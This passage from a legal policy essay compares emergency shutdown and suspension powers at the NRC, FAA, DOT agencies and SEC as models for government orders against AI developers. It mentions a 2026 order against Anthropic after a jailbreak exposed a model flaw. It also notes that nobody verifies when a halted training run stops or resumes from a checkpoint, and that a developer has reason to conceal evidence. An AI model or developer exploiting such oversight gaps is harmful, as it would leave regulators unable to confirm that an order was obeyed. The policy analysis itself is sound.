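The NRC has also used orders to stop reactors that were supplying electricity. On 13 March 1979 it ordered five to shut down within 48 hours: Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania, FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee, and Surry 1 and 2 in Virginia. The engineering firm Stone & Webster had used a computer program to calculate the stress an earthquake would put on the plants' pipes. The program let forces in opposite directions cancel each other, so it could underestimate the stress. Some of the pipes belonged to safety systems that operators would need after an earthquake.

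The NRC no longer had reliable evidence that the pipes would hold in an earthquake, although no pipe had failed and no earthquake was expected. The owners could supply that evidence only by redoing the calculations and strengthening any weak supports. Maine Yankee was running again within about three months, while others stayed shut until August.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down the one reactor running at its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and to keep the other, already closed for refuelling, out of service. Control-room operators had been sleeping on duty from time to time for at least five months, and supervisors had tolerated it. The company had to retrain its operators and change its management before the NRC would let it restart. One reactor restarted in spring 1989, more than two years after the order, and the other late that year.

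In both cases, the length of the shutdown depended on how long it took to fix the problem. A fast ruling on immediate effectiveness would have helped an owner who thought the NRC had its facts wrong, but it would have done little for one who accepted the facts and still had to satisfy the agency before restarting.

### What makes the power workable

A reactor's operating licence includes technical specifications, which list in detail the equipment and conditions needed for safe operation. If the operators cannot meet one of them, they must fix the problem or shut down within the time the specifications allow. When an order arrives, the operators already have written procedures for complying and have practised them.

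The procedures matter because a reactor's fuel continues to give off heat after shutdown, and the operators must keep cooling it. A badly drafted order to stop all work could cause the accident it was meant to prevent. The Sheffield order addressed this kind of risk by requiring the company to keep guarding and maintaining the waste.

Since the late 1970s the NRC has also stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants, normally at least two at each site. They can enter the control room, read the operating records and check that a reactor has shut down. They do not catch everything. Peach Bottom had resident inspectors, but the NRC learned from a tip that operators there were sleeping on duty. Having inspectors on site also does not ensure that the agency will act. In 2001 the NRC let Davis-Besse delay a shutdown.

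A developer can stop a training run by saving a checkpoint and halting the computation. This is easier than stopping a reactor, which still needs cooling after it shuts down. But no federal licence sets the conditions under which the developer must stop, and no resident inspector is there to confirm that it has stopped or to notice if it resumes from the checkpoint.

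## Emergency suspension of aviation certificates and the fast appeal

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses pilots, mechanics, airlines, charter companies and repair stations by issuing certificates, which it can suspend or revoke. Holders can appeal to a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). If the FAA declares an emergency, the holder must stop using the certificate immediately, but the NTSB must then decide any appeal by deadlines set by statute.

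### How an emergency finding removes the stay

In an ordinary case, the certificate holder keeps working while the dispute goes on. Section 44709 of title 49 of the U.S. Code lets the FAA suspend or revoke a certificate if it decides after an investigation that safety and the public interest require it. The FAA must first give its reasons and hear the holder's answer. Once the FAA issues the order, the holder has 20 days to appeal, and an appeal stays the order until the NTSB decides.

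In an emergency, the FAA must still tell the certificate holder its reasons for an order, but it need not hear the holder's answer first. If the Administrator advises the NTSB that an emergency exists and that safety requires the order to take effect immediately, an appeal does not stay the order as it normally would.

Section 46105(c) of the same title gives the Administrator a broader power. If he is "of the opinion" that a safety emergency exists, he can issue orders and regulations with or without notice, such as an order grounding a whole type of aircraft. The section sets aside the Administrative Procedure Act's procedural rules, including the notice that section 558(c) normally guarantees to licence holders, but the Administrator must immediately begin a proceeding about the emergency.

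Neither section defines an emergency, and the FAA reads the word broadly. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1998), a study by Congress's audit agency, traced the current approach to 1990, when the FAA decided that it should generally revoke a certificate at once if the holder had shown a lack of qualification. Emergency revocations rose from 184 in fiscal year 1990 to between 264 and 382 a year afterwards.

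A certificate holder can be unqualified because of poor judgment as well as poor skill, so falsifying maintenance records or flying drunk counts. The FAA does not need to expect an accident on the next flight, but it does consider whether the holder is likely to use the certificate. For example, it would not need an emergency order against a pilot who was in prison or in hospital.

### The timetable

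Suppose the FAA revokes a charter company's certificate by emergency order on 1 March. On the last permitted day, the company petitions the NTSB to review the emergency finding, and the petition also counts as its appeal against the revocation. The table shows the timeline under the statute and part 821 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR text), assuming each side uses all the time it has.

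| Latest date | Step | Facts and burden of proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The company receives the order and stops flying | Nobody outside the FAA has tested the charges |
| 3 March | The company petitions against the emergency finding | It may attach evidence that there is no emergency |
| 5 March | The FAA replies to any reasons the company gave | The FAA may attach evidence about the emergency |
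| 8 March | An NTSB law judge rules on the petition without a hearing | The judge assumes that the FAA's factual allegations are true |
| 11 March | The FAA files its complaint | The complaint sets out the charges for the hearing |
| 16 March | The company answers | The judge may treat any charge it does not deny as admitted |
| 2 April | The judge holds a hearing and announces a decision at the end | The FAA must prove its case |
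| 4 April | The losing side appeals to the NTSB's board members | The members will check whether a preponderance of the evidence supports the judge's findings |
| 2 May | The board members decide | The FAA's own findings of fact do not bind them |

A preponderance means a fact is more likely true than not. After the board members decide, either side can go to court, and the court must accept the board's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them.

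The 60 days run from the appeal, so the process can take 62 days from the order. A company that does not contest the emergency finding has ten days to appeal, so the final decision could come as late as day 70. It can also waive the fast timetable to gain time to prepare, but the order normally stays in force during that time.

At the first stage, the law judge assumes the charges are true and asks whether a stay would probably compromise aviation safety. The company can argue that the alleged conduct poses no urgent danger, but it cannot win by showing that the conduct never happened. NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* (2012) describes a pilot who successfully argued that he posed no urgent danger. The FAA had revoked his certificates because he allegedly left a testing centre before completing a random drug test. He showed that he had passed a breath test and, within about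 three hours, a drug test at the same centre, which he paid for himself. The judge could accept that he had left early and still conclude that he was not an immediate danger.

If the judge sets the emergency finding aside, the order is put on hold at once, and the FAA cannot appeal that ruling to the board members. But an appeal after the full hearing puts the judge's decision on hold. So if the judge refused the company's petition on 8 March but rejected the FAA's charges on 2 April, the FAA could appeal and keep the company grounded until May.

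The NTSB must decide the appeal within 60 days, but the statute has no provision ending the order if the NTSB misses that deadline.

### Air Trek

The FAA revoked the air carrier Air Trek's certificate on an emergency basis, and the company challenged the FAA's case. According to the NTSB, its board members found the case unsupported in 2009 and awarded Air Trek its lawyers' fees in 2010.

The timetable would have been little help to Air Trek in the first week. Air Trek complained that the FAA had no good case, but a judge ruling on a petition by day 7 would have had to assume that the FAA's allegations were true. The FAA would not have had to prove them until the hearing, up to 30 days after the appeal. Even if Air Trek had won there, an FAA appeal could have kept the company grounded until the board members ruled, up to 60 days after Air Trek's own appeal.

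The fee award repaid only part of what a wrongly grounded carrier loses. The Equal Access to Justice Act, under which the award was made, covers legal fees and expenses where the government's case was not substantially justified, but not lost income from cancelled flights. A company may not recover even its fees if the FAA drops the case early. In *Turner and Coonan*, which reached a federal appeals court in 2010, the NTSB had refused fees to two applicants because the FAA withdrew its charges before the hearing, so they had not formally won.

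### How often the FAA loses

None of the early challenges to the emergency finding itself succeeded. Congress created this review in April 2000, and certificate holders had filed 24 petitions by the end of that October, according to AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”*. Judges rejected six on procedural grounds and refused a stay in the other 18. Three of the six failed because they didn't give specific reasons, but the current rules no longer require them. A petition did succeed later, in the case of the pilot with the drug test. The count covers only the first few months, so it doesn't measure today's success rate.

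Final outcomes are better documented, though the figures are old. GAO examined 3,742 cases that the FAA began with an emergency order and closed in fiscal years 1990 to 1997. More than three-quarters ended in a suspension or revocation. The FAA dropped 170, or 4.5%, because it found no violation or too little evidence, and another 52, or 1.4%, ended in a reversal. In 322 of the 2,311 emergency revocations, the holder ultimately received only a suspension.

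Only 118 of the 3,742 orders were against operators such as airlines, air taxis and airports. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1991) examined small operators and found 52 emergency revocations of air taxi and commuter certificates between January 1987 and May 1991, none involving a major airline. Five of the 52, or about one in ten, were later overturned or reduced to a lesser penalty.

A low reversal rate is some evidence that the FAA chooses its cases carefully. FAA officials told GAO that they were reluctant to issue emergency orders without clear and convincing evidence, and that senior staff reviewed cases against airlines and repair stations beforehand. But the rate doesn't measure how often the FAA is wrong, because a company that runs out of money has little reason to keep fighting for its certificate, and a judge who must assume the charges are true will seldom find an error in them.

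### What pilots and operators want changed

A grounded charter company still has to pay for its aircraft, hangar and staff, and its customers can go elsewhere. It may fail before day 60 even if it would have won its appeal. The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2012) said that the FAA had used emergency orders where the ordinary procedure would have been right, and that several companies with outstanding safety records "no longer exist" as a result. The NBAA did not name the companies, so it is hard to judge how common this is. Individual pilots face the same problem, since they can't work as pilots while the order is in effect.

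Critics also doubt that all these cases are emergencies. In half of the cases GAO studied, the FAA took more than 132 days to issue the order after learning of the violation. It acted within ten days in only 4% of cases. Certificate holders could keep flying or repairing aircraft throughout the investigation, but had to stop the day the order arrived.

The FAA says it often does not know at first that a case is an emergency. Inspectors may have to check months of training or maintenance records before they can show that someone falsified them. This justifies some of the delay, but it does not explain why the holder could not have answered the charges in the meantime. GAO also found that in half of the cases, the agency's lawyers took more than 20 days to issue the order after inspectors recommended emergency action.

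Delay can even give the FAA a reason to allege something more serious. Under the NTSB's stale complaint rule, a judge can dismiss charges about conduct that occurred more than six months before the FAA notified the certificate holder, unless the charges would show a lack of qualification. *The FAA is declaring emergencies to get priority handling from the NTSB*, a December 2024 article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, accuses the agency of exploiting this exception by letting cases drag on, then alleging a lack of qualification and seeking emergency revocation. It adds that the FAA can serve the order over the holidays, when a pilot may struggle to find a lawyer within two days.

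Most of the groups that asked the NTSB to change its rules before 2012 objected to the assumption that the FAA's allegations are true. The Transport Workers Union compared an emergency order to a preliminary injunction, a court order that binds a party before trial, and wanted the FAA to show that it was likely to win. The Air Line Pilots Association wanted the FAA to produce its evidence as soon as a pilot filed a petition. Three other groups wanted judges to consider how long the FAA had known about the conduct before it acted.

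The FAA replied that Congress had given it the power to act immediately and had never asked for a separate trial of the facts in the first week. It said it followed published criteria for declaring emergencies and the 60-day appeal already let certificate holders contest the charges quickly. The NTSB largely agreed. It did not think an agency's judgment about public safety was comparable to a private request for an injunction, and it later said it lacked the resources to hold hearings on petitions, according to AOPA's *Final rule hones NTSB role in enforcement appeals*.

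The NTSB's point about resources is a good reason not to hold a hearing within five days, but a weaker reason not to look at the FAA's evidence at all. A judge could read the investigation report and decide whether adequate evidence supports the charges, as the NRC's judges do. That would take longer, since the NRC's judges needed several weeks in *Safety Light* and *Shea*, but a judge could reject a charge with no evidence much sooner.

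The choice between speed and scrutiny would have mattered in June 2026, when Anthropic and the government disagreed mainly about how serious the flaw in Fable 5 was. A judge applying the NTSB's rule would have assumed the government was right, so a ruling within five days would not have settled that disagreement.

### What the Pilot's Bill of Rights changed

In August 2012 Congress passed the Pilot's Bill of Rights, which made the NTSB more independent of the FAA. Until then, the NTSB had to follow the FAA's interpretations of aviation law and its written policies on penalties unless they were arbitrary or unlawful, so the FAA could influence an appeal by deciding what its own rules meant. The Act removed that requirement from section 44709. It also required NTSB hearings to follow the Federal Rules of Evidence as far as practicable and let federal district courts review the NTSB's decisions.

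The two-day, five-day and 60-day limits remained, as did the assumption at the first stage, which comes from the NTSB's own rules, not the statute. In October 2012 the NTSB revised those rules to confirm that judges may consider the holder's evidence about the emergency, but it kept the assumption. NBAA (2012) called this "fundamentally unfair" in December and argued that it was contrary to what Congress intended in the new Act.

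### Why a separate reviewer matters

The NTSB has no stake in defending the order, unlike the FAA, whose staff investigated the case and whose managers approved it. The NTSB's experience of accidents also gives it good reason to take safety seriously. NTSB rules forbid the FAA to discuss the merits of a case privately with the judge.

Because the NTSB is separate from the FAA, an NTSB judge can suspend an FAA emergency order without the FAA's consent. At the NRC, Joseph Shea's ban continued even after he won before a licensing board, because the commissioners had to act first. Anthropic was in a weaker position than Shea or an FAA certificate holder, since its appeal would have gone to an official who worked for the person who signed the letter.

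That independence now looks less secure. By law, the President can remove the NTSB's five board members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025), the Supreme Court let President Trump keep two members of other boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals, although similar laws protected them. The Court thought the government was likely to show that both boards exercised considerable executive power. One of them, the Merit Systems Protection Board, hears federal employees' appeals against their agencies, which is close to the NTSB's work on certificates.

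The order in *Wilcox* was temporary and did not concern the NTSB, but Trump had removed the NTSB's vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, earlier the same month. If a President can dismiss board members at will, they and the FAA Administrator whose orders they review depend on the same person for their jobs. An agency needs good cause to remove the law judges who rule on petitions, but the Merit Systems Protection Board decides whether good cause exists, so the judges' protection depends partly on a board whose own members are vulnerable to removal.

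Removing board members could also stop the review. The NTSB needs three members for a quorum, and with fewer it could not decide an appeal by day 60. Because the statute does not limit how long an emergency order lasts, a grounded company would stay grounded while it waited for new members. Congress could prevent this by making an emergency order lapse on day 60 unless the NTSB has upheld it.

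## Emergency transport orders against one operator and against a whole industry

An FAA emergency order against a charter company is based on something the company did. The FAA can also ground every aircraft of one model, including those flown by airlines whose maintenance and flying nobody has criticised. Other parts of the Department of Transportation have comparable powers over railways, trucks, hazardous cargo and pipelines. They can stop one operator because of its conduct or the state of its equipment, or restrict a whole industry because its members share a hazard.

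### Shared hazards and individual fault

Pipeline law separates the two kinds of order most clearly. *Pipeline Safety* (2019), a final rule from the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), describes both. Under an older power, PHMSA issues a corrective action order when it finds a particular pipeline hazardous. It must consider, where relevant, the pipe's age, manufacturer and resistance to corrosion, what flows through it and how many people live nearby. If waiting would probably cause serious harm, it can issue the order before a hearing, and the operator then gets an expedited review. PHMSA has historically used these orders against one operator at a time.

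Congress added an industry-wide power in 2016. PHMSA expects to use it when a natural disaster damages many pipelines in one region, when a serious flaw turns up in parts that several operators bought, or when an accident reveals that a common practice is unsafe. PHMSA must have evidence connecting the operators to a common danger, but it need not show that any of them broke a rule.

Trade associations objected that a violation should not by itself justify an emergency order, because the operator would have had no chance to contest the alleged violation. PHMSA replied that a suspected violation could be among the facts behind an order, but that the order would not determine that anyone had committed one. PHMSA's task is therefore easier than the NRC staff's was in the case of Joseph Shea, whose ban depended on what he knew.

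A wide order can also do more damage. Before issuing one, PHMSA must weigh its effect on public health and safety, the national or regional economy, national security and the operators' ability to keep supplying customers. It must also consult other agencies and outside experts as it considers appropriate. The Interstate Natural Gas Association of America wanted to require consultation every time, but PHMSA kept its discretion because an emergency may not leave time for it.

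The constitutional right to a hearing weakens as the number of people affected grows. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a Denver property owner had no right to be heard before Colorado raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city by 40%. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that people affected by such a general rule are protected by their political power over those who make it. He contrasted this with an earlier case in which officials had singled out a few owners on individual grounds. Grounding all aircraft of one model resembles the Denver increase, although an airline may have good reasons to think its own aircraft are sound.

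Pipeline operators have more protection than the Denver owner did. Any operator that asks for a formal hearing gets one before an administrative law judge, and PHMSA must prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence. An operator can also ask the agency to lift the order for it alone because its circumstances differ. But the agency can combine similar petitions, which a refiners' association opposed, arguing that each company has its own right to review.

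### Four emergency powers compared

Title 49 of the U.S. Code contains all four powers. Section 20104 (*Emergency authority*) covers railways, section 521(b)(5) trucks and buses, section 5121(d) hazardous materials, and section 60117(p) pipelines. The pipeline provision was subsection (o) when PHMSA wrote its rule.

| Power | Trigger | Review | Lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | An unsafe condition or practice causes an emergency involving a hazard of death, injury or significant environmental harm | A formal hearing, on petition | 30 days after the order if review is unfinished, unless the Secretary of Transportation decides in writing that the emergency continues |
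| Trucks and buses | A safety violation poses an imminent hazard | Within 10 days of the order | None in the statute |
| Hazardous materials | A violation or unsafe condition constitutes or causes an imminent hazard | A formal hearing, on a petition within 20 days of the order | 30 days after the petition if review is unfinished, unless the Secretary decides in writing that the hazard continues |
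| Pipelines | An unsafe condition or practice constitutes or causes an imminent hazard | A decision on petition, with a formal hearing on request | The same as for hazardous materials |

For pipelines, a hazard is imminent if there is a substantial likelihood that serious harm may occur before a formal proceeding to reduce the risk could reasonably be expected to finish. The harm therefore need not be hours away, and more hazards qualify when the proceeding takes longer.

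None of the 30-day limits firmly caps how long an order lasts. Each applies only if someone files a petition, and the Secretary can prevent the lapse with a written decision. That decision is especially important for railroads, because an order can be due to lapse before the hearing opens. Under the rule as reproduced by FindLaw, a railroad first attends a conference with the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) and then has 15 days to request a hearing. An older copy of the rule at Chan Robles gives the agency 14 days to begin the hearing. If a railroad petitions at once, the conference takes place three days after the order, and both sides use all their time, the hearing opens on day 32, just after the order was due to lapse.

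For pipelines, PHMSA also required itself to reassess the hazard if an order lasts more than 365 days. It must then either rescind the order or start a rulemaking, in which the public can comment on making the requirements permanent.

The railway law also lets a railway employee ask a federal court to compel an order if the Secretary unreasonably fails to issue one and the employee may face imminent injury as a result.

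Congress created the hazardous materials power in 2005 because going to court took too long. Until then, the Department of Transportation needed the Justice Department to sue for a restraining order or injunction, and could rarely get one before the shipment arrived. The pipeline power was still untested three years after Congress created it, according to *PHMSA Updates its Latest Enforcement Tool*, a note on the 2019 rule by the law firm Bracewell.

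### One closed railway and every oil train

FRA's *EO 21 Notice 1* is an order against one railroad. It barred anyone from running trains on about 230 miles of the NWP line in northern California until the company had repaired its track and crossing signals and trained its employees to maintain them. The danger came from that company's track and practices, so closing other railroads would not have reduced it, and the company knew what it had to do to reopen.

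The FRA chose a wider order after a disaster in Canada. On 6 July 2013 an unattended train carrying crude oil rolled into the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic and exploded, killing 47 people. Railroads in the United States also left such trains unattended. On 2 August the FRA ordered all railroads to stop leaving trains with large quantities of certain hazardous materials unattended on main lines, unless they had a plan specifying where and when doing so was safe.

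The Department of Transportation followed with two orders under its hazardous materials power. In February 2014 it required companies shipping crude oil by rail to test the oil so they would classify its dangers correctly. In May it required railroads to tell state emergency officials about trains carrying more than a million gallons of crude from the Bakken oilfields, centred on North Dakota.

These orders let the oil trains keep running but required every railroad to take the same precaution, so none could undercut the others by skipping it. This approach works when officials know of a precaution that reduces the danger, which they may not after an unexplained air crash.

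### The DC-10 in 1979

On 25 May 1979 the left engine of an American Airlines DC-10 came off during take-off from Chicago, and the crash killed 273 people. The FAA first ordered inspections and let aircraft that passed return to service. After inspectors found more damage to the pylons, the structures that attach the engines to the wings, the FAA grounded all US DC-10s on 6 June. The grounding lasted until 13 July.

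The NTSB traced the pylon damage to maintenance. American's mechanics had removed the engine and pylon as one unit with a forklift instead of taking the engine off first. Airlines that had never used this shortcut still lost five weeks of flying. Grounding only the airlines that used it would have been fairer, but the FAA would have had to be confident in early June that the cracks had no other cause.

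### The 737 MAX, 2019 to 2020

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive about the aircraft's flight-control software, MCAS. The software could force the plane into a dive if a sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air gave false readings (AIN 2019). The fleet continued flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 on board.

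China grounded its 737 MAX fleet the next day. That day the FAA sent other countries' regulators its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019), telling them it was supporting the Ethiopian investigation, but it let the aircraft keep flying. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) stopped flights from 19:00 UTC on 12 March. Its *Suspension of Flight Operations* (2019) acknowledged that investigators had not yet established the exact causes. The United States was the last country to act, according to AVweb's *FAA Brass Overruled Engineers On MAX Grounding*.

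Some FAA engineers in Seattle wanted to ground the Boeing 737 MAX because the two accidents looked alike. Senior officials preferred to wait for better data, The Independent reported from a 2023 investigation by the Transportation Department's inspector general. On 12 March one engineer drafted an analysis that put the risk at more than 13 times the agency's guideline, according to Reuters' *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*. AP's *Report FAA overruled engineers let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023) says an official told the inspector general that the analysis implied a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days.

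At a constant rate, a 25% chance over 60 days is about 1.4% over three days, or an average of about two deaths with 150 people on board. The FAA's short wait was therefore less risky than the 60-day figure suggests, and that figure was only an engineer's draft estimate. By the same calculation, though, a longer wait would soon have been indefensible.

The law did not require the FAA to wait, since section 46105(c) leaves the matter to the Administrator's opinion. According to CNN (2023), the inspector general found that the agency usually waited for detailed data, but called its processes outdated. HSToday reports that those processes are designed to leave room for engineers' judgment and that the FAA had not updated its guidance in over a decade. The FAA accepted the inspector general's recommendations.

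The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March and explained why in *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019). Wreckage showed how the Ethiopian aircraft was configured just after take-off, and refined satellite data clarified its flight path. Both resembled the Lion Air accident closely enough to raise "the possibility of a shared cause", though the FAA did not claim to have proved one. Boeing said the same day that it had full confidence in the aircraft but had recommended suspending the worldwide fleet.

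The order let aircraft already in the air finish their flights. Airlines could get permits to fly empty aircraft to storage or repair, and Boeing could get permission for test flights of design changes. Without the exception for test flights, Boeing could not have done the tests it needed to get the order lifted.

The FAA set no end date for the grounding. Anyone with a substantial interest could petition a federal appeals court within 60 days, but airlines had no equivalent of the fast NTSB appeal available to a company that loses its certificate. The FAA had to begin a proceeding immediately, but it did not publish its proposed repairs for public comment until 6 August 2020, almost 17 months after the grounding.

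Engineers spent much of that time finding out what was wrong. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) records that the agency, working with Boeing, airlines, foreign regulators and review panels, identified seven safety issues. Boeing submitted a new software design that used two flight-control computers at once, which was then tested to see how it handled failures.

The FAA rescinded the order on 18 November 2020 and replaced it with a directive requiring repairs to each existing American aircraft before its next flight. Airlines also had to complete new pilot training and maintenance, according to the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020). 2LT's *Some US FAA staff said Boeing 737 MAX should be grounded* reports that the 20-month grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion.

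### The MD-11, 2025 to 2026

On 4 November 2025 a UPS MD-11 cargo plane lost its left engine and pylon during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky, and crashed, killing more than a dozen people. UPS and FedEx had each grounded their MD-11s before the FAA did so on 8 November, according to *Some UPS and FedEx planes are grounded* (Duster, 2025).

This time the FAA acted after a single crash. It did not know why the engine had come off, but the physical failure was obvious, whereas the link between the two 737 MAX crashes was in flight data and software. On 14 November it extended the ban to the DC-10 and a converted version, the MD-10, because their pylons were similar. The ban affected 167 American aircraft, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025).

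Many of those aircraft were already out of use. According to ch-aviation, only seven DC-10s were active in the United States, and 10 Tanker Air Carrier, Omega Air and Orbis operated them. None of these operators was involved in the UPS accident.

The legal form also differed from that of 2019. An airworthiness directive is a regulation, and an agency must normally take public comment before issuing one. The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency skip that step for "good cause", and the FAA cited the danger to the public. It accepted comments afterwards, until 8 January 2026. Operators could also propose an alternative way to comply, so a company with unusual aircraft or repairs could seek individual relief.

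Under the directive, an aircraft could fly again once its operator had inspected and corrected it using a method the FAA had approved. But the FAA did not approve Boeing's method for the MD-11 until May 2026. Kulisch reports in *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service* that airlines had to replace a structural component with a new part that FedEx had helped Boeing develop. FedEx flew its first commercial MD-11 flights on 10 May, six months after the ban began.

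In a letter from Congress on 24 April, McGarvey (2026) urged the FAA to ground the aircraft permanently by another emergency directive. An emergency order is a poor way to impose a permanent ban, because the reason for skipping public comment weakens once the aircraft are grounded.

Transport Topics' *FAA Ends MD-11 Grounding After Boeing Review* reports that Boeing warned MD-11 operators in 2011 that the component had failed in three aircraft. The NTSB was examining how UPS had applied Boeing's inspection advice, and what Boeing and the FAA had told each other. If UPS's inspections were at fault, FedEx lost the use of its MD-11s for six months partly because of a rival's mistake. But investigators also found fatigue cracks in a part common to the fleet, so the FAA had good reason to ground all MD-11s, not just those UPS operated.

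### What happens to competitors

Stopping one operator works when the danger is specific to that operator. Suppose four trucking firms each carry 100 loads a week, and only one has faulty brakes, which fail on one trip in 1,000. If regulators stop that firm and its customers move to the other three, the expected number of failures falls from 0.1 a week to zero. If all four firms have the same faulty brakes, the expected number is 0.4 a week, and stopping one firm doesn't change it because the same loads travel on equally dangerous trucks.

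A firm ordered to stop loses business whether the danger is specific to it or shared by the industry. The loss is fair if the firm's own neglect caused the danger, and it gives other firms a reason to maintain their brakes. But when all the firms have the same defect, stopping one mostly benefits those the regulator has not yet inspected. A firm that expects to be stopped alone also has less reason to report a defect it discovers.

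An order covering every firm avoids this problem, but it disrupts the public more, because customers can't switch to another operator. Regulators therefore have reason to stop one operator when they can trace the danger to its conduct, and to restrict all of them when they trace it to a shared part or practice or can't yet tell where it lies. They can limit the disruption by requiring a precaution instead of a complete stop, as with the oil trains.

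An order that treats every operator alike can still affect them differently. The MD-11 grounding could cost FedEx up to $175 million, according to AVweb's *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations*. FedEx plans to fly the aircraft until 2032, while UPS retired its fleet. An airline with no MD-11s lost nothing and could bid for the cargo that the grounded planes would have carried. The 737 MAX order covered every airline that flew the aircraft but only one manufacturer, Boeing, and Airbus could keep selling its competing jets during the 20-month grounding.

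The June 2026 letter to Anthropic was an order against one firm. If rival models could find the same software flaws, as Anthropic claimed, the order sent customers to models with a similar ability and did little to reduce the danger. Stopping one company made sense if officials were right that the jailbreak exposed something much worse in Anthropic's models.

Halting a training run would raise the same problem more severely. A grounded airline can resume the same routes with the same aircraft. A developer that resumes from a checkpoint after 60 days has kept its earlier work, but its competitors have had 60 more days of training and may have released a better model. The developer would therefore have a strong reason to fight an order or conceal evidence that might lead to one.

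Halting every developer's comparable runs would remove that disadvantage among American companies, though not against foreign ones. It would also require evidence that the runs share a hazard. The FAA could extend the MD-11 ban to the DC-10 within six days because it could compare the two pylon designs. No federal agency approves the design of a training run, so officials who found a danger in one would have to ask the other developers whether their runs posed it too.

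## Securities trading suspensions and the ten-day limit

The FAA's order grounding the 737 MAX had no end date and lasted 20 months. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates trading in shares and bonds, can halt trading in a company's shares without warning, but only for ten business days. For decades it extended suspensions by issuing consecutive ten-day orders, until a man who owned 13 shares challenged the practice in court.

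### What section 12(k) allows

Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 15*, contains three separate powers.

| Power | Condition | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend trading in one security | In the SEC's opinion, the public interest and the protection of investors require it | 10 business days |
| Suspend all trading | The same opinion, and the President tells the SEC that he does not disapprove | 90 calendar days |
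| Change or add market rules by emergency order | A major disturbance disrupts the markets or threatens to | 10 business days, or up to 30 calendar days if the SEC finds that the emergency continues |

The SEC can suspend trading in a single security without a hearing or findings on a record. Brokers and dealers must then stop trading it. The suspension affects every investor, including those who did nothing wrong, and the company may also be innocent if outsiders were manipulating its share price.

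An emergency order can restrict one practice while leaving the market open. In September 2008, during the financial crisis, the SEC banned short selling in the shares of about 800 financial companies. A short seller sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back more cheaply, and the SEC feared that this was driving down bank share prices. Investors could still sell shares they owned. The SEC extended the ban beyond its first ten business days and let it end on 8 October, within the 30-day limit.

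After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the House of Representatives' *Emergency Securities Response Act* (2001) described a bill that would have allowed emergency orders of up to 90 calendar days in some circumstances. When Congress rewrote the power to issue them in 2004, it set the limit at 30 calendar days.

### Thirty-seven orders in a row

Canadian Javelin was a mining company controlled by John Doyle, an American financier who became a fugitive. On 29 November 1973 the SEC suspended trading in its shares, apparently because the company had put out misleading press releases. The SEC kept renewing the suspension with ten-day orders until 26 January 1975. Trading resumed for three months, until the SEC suspended it again on 29 April because Canadian police were investigating suspected manipulation of the share price. This time the SEC issued 37 consecutive orders, which together lasted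 370 days.

Samuel Sloan, a small New York broker, owned 13 of the shares, but The New Republic reports that he was short 33,400 when the first series began. He therefore owed shares that he could no longer buy in the American market. He was also in trouble with the SEC over his record-keeping and lack of capital, and it revoked his broker's registration the day before the second series started.

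Sloan first sued over the suspensions in 1974 and lost. He then took a second case to a federal appeals court, which dismissed it in October 1975 so that the SEC could give him the hearing it had offered there. Sloan applied at once, but the SEC rejected his application because it was unsworn and had other defects. He sent a sworn version in March 1976. The SEC refused the hearing on 21 April, 11 days before the last suspension ended, and Sloan returned to court on 23 April.

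Sloan won in the appeals court. Anderson (1976), in *Sloan v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, held that owning even 13 shares gave him the right to sue, because a suspension stopped him from selling them just as an injunction would. The court found that the SEC had enough evidence of manipulation to justify the first ten days, but that the law did not let it keep renewing the order. The SEC appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court, where Sloan, who was not a lawyer, argued his own case.

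### Orders that expire before a court can review them

Federal courts normally dismiss a case as moot once a ruling can no longer affect the dispute. The last order suspending trading in Canadian Javelin had ended almost two years before the Supreme Court heard argument in March 1978. The SEC's general counsel, Harvey Pitt, said he thought the case was moot but wanted a ruling anyway, according to the transcript of *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Samuel H. Sloan* (1978).

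The Supreme Court decided *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) under an exception to the rule against hearing disputes that have already ended. The exception applies when the government's action is too short for a court to review before it ends and the same person can reasonably expect to face it again. Nobody disputed the first condition, since a lawsuit takes far longer than ten or even twenty days. Sloan met the second because he apparently still owned Canadian Javelin shares, and the SEC had already imposed two year-long suspensions on them. He also owned other securities, and Pitt said the SEC used consecutive orders to suspend trading in about 20 securities a year.

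The exception lets a court settle the law for future suspensions, but it cannot restore the trading days already lost. It may not help a company if the SEC is unlikely to suspend trading in its stock again. By contrast, an FAA order grounding a charter company lasts long enough for the NTSB to overturn it. A short time limit reduces the harm from a mistaken order, but it also makes it harder to get a ruling that the order was mistaken.

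### Why the SEC could not keep renewing

The SEC argued that the ten-day limit applied to each order separately, so it could suspend trading indefinitely as long as it decided every ten days that the public interest still required the suspension. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for six justices, thought this reading possible but unnatural. He read ten days as the maximum for any single set of circumstances.

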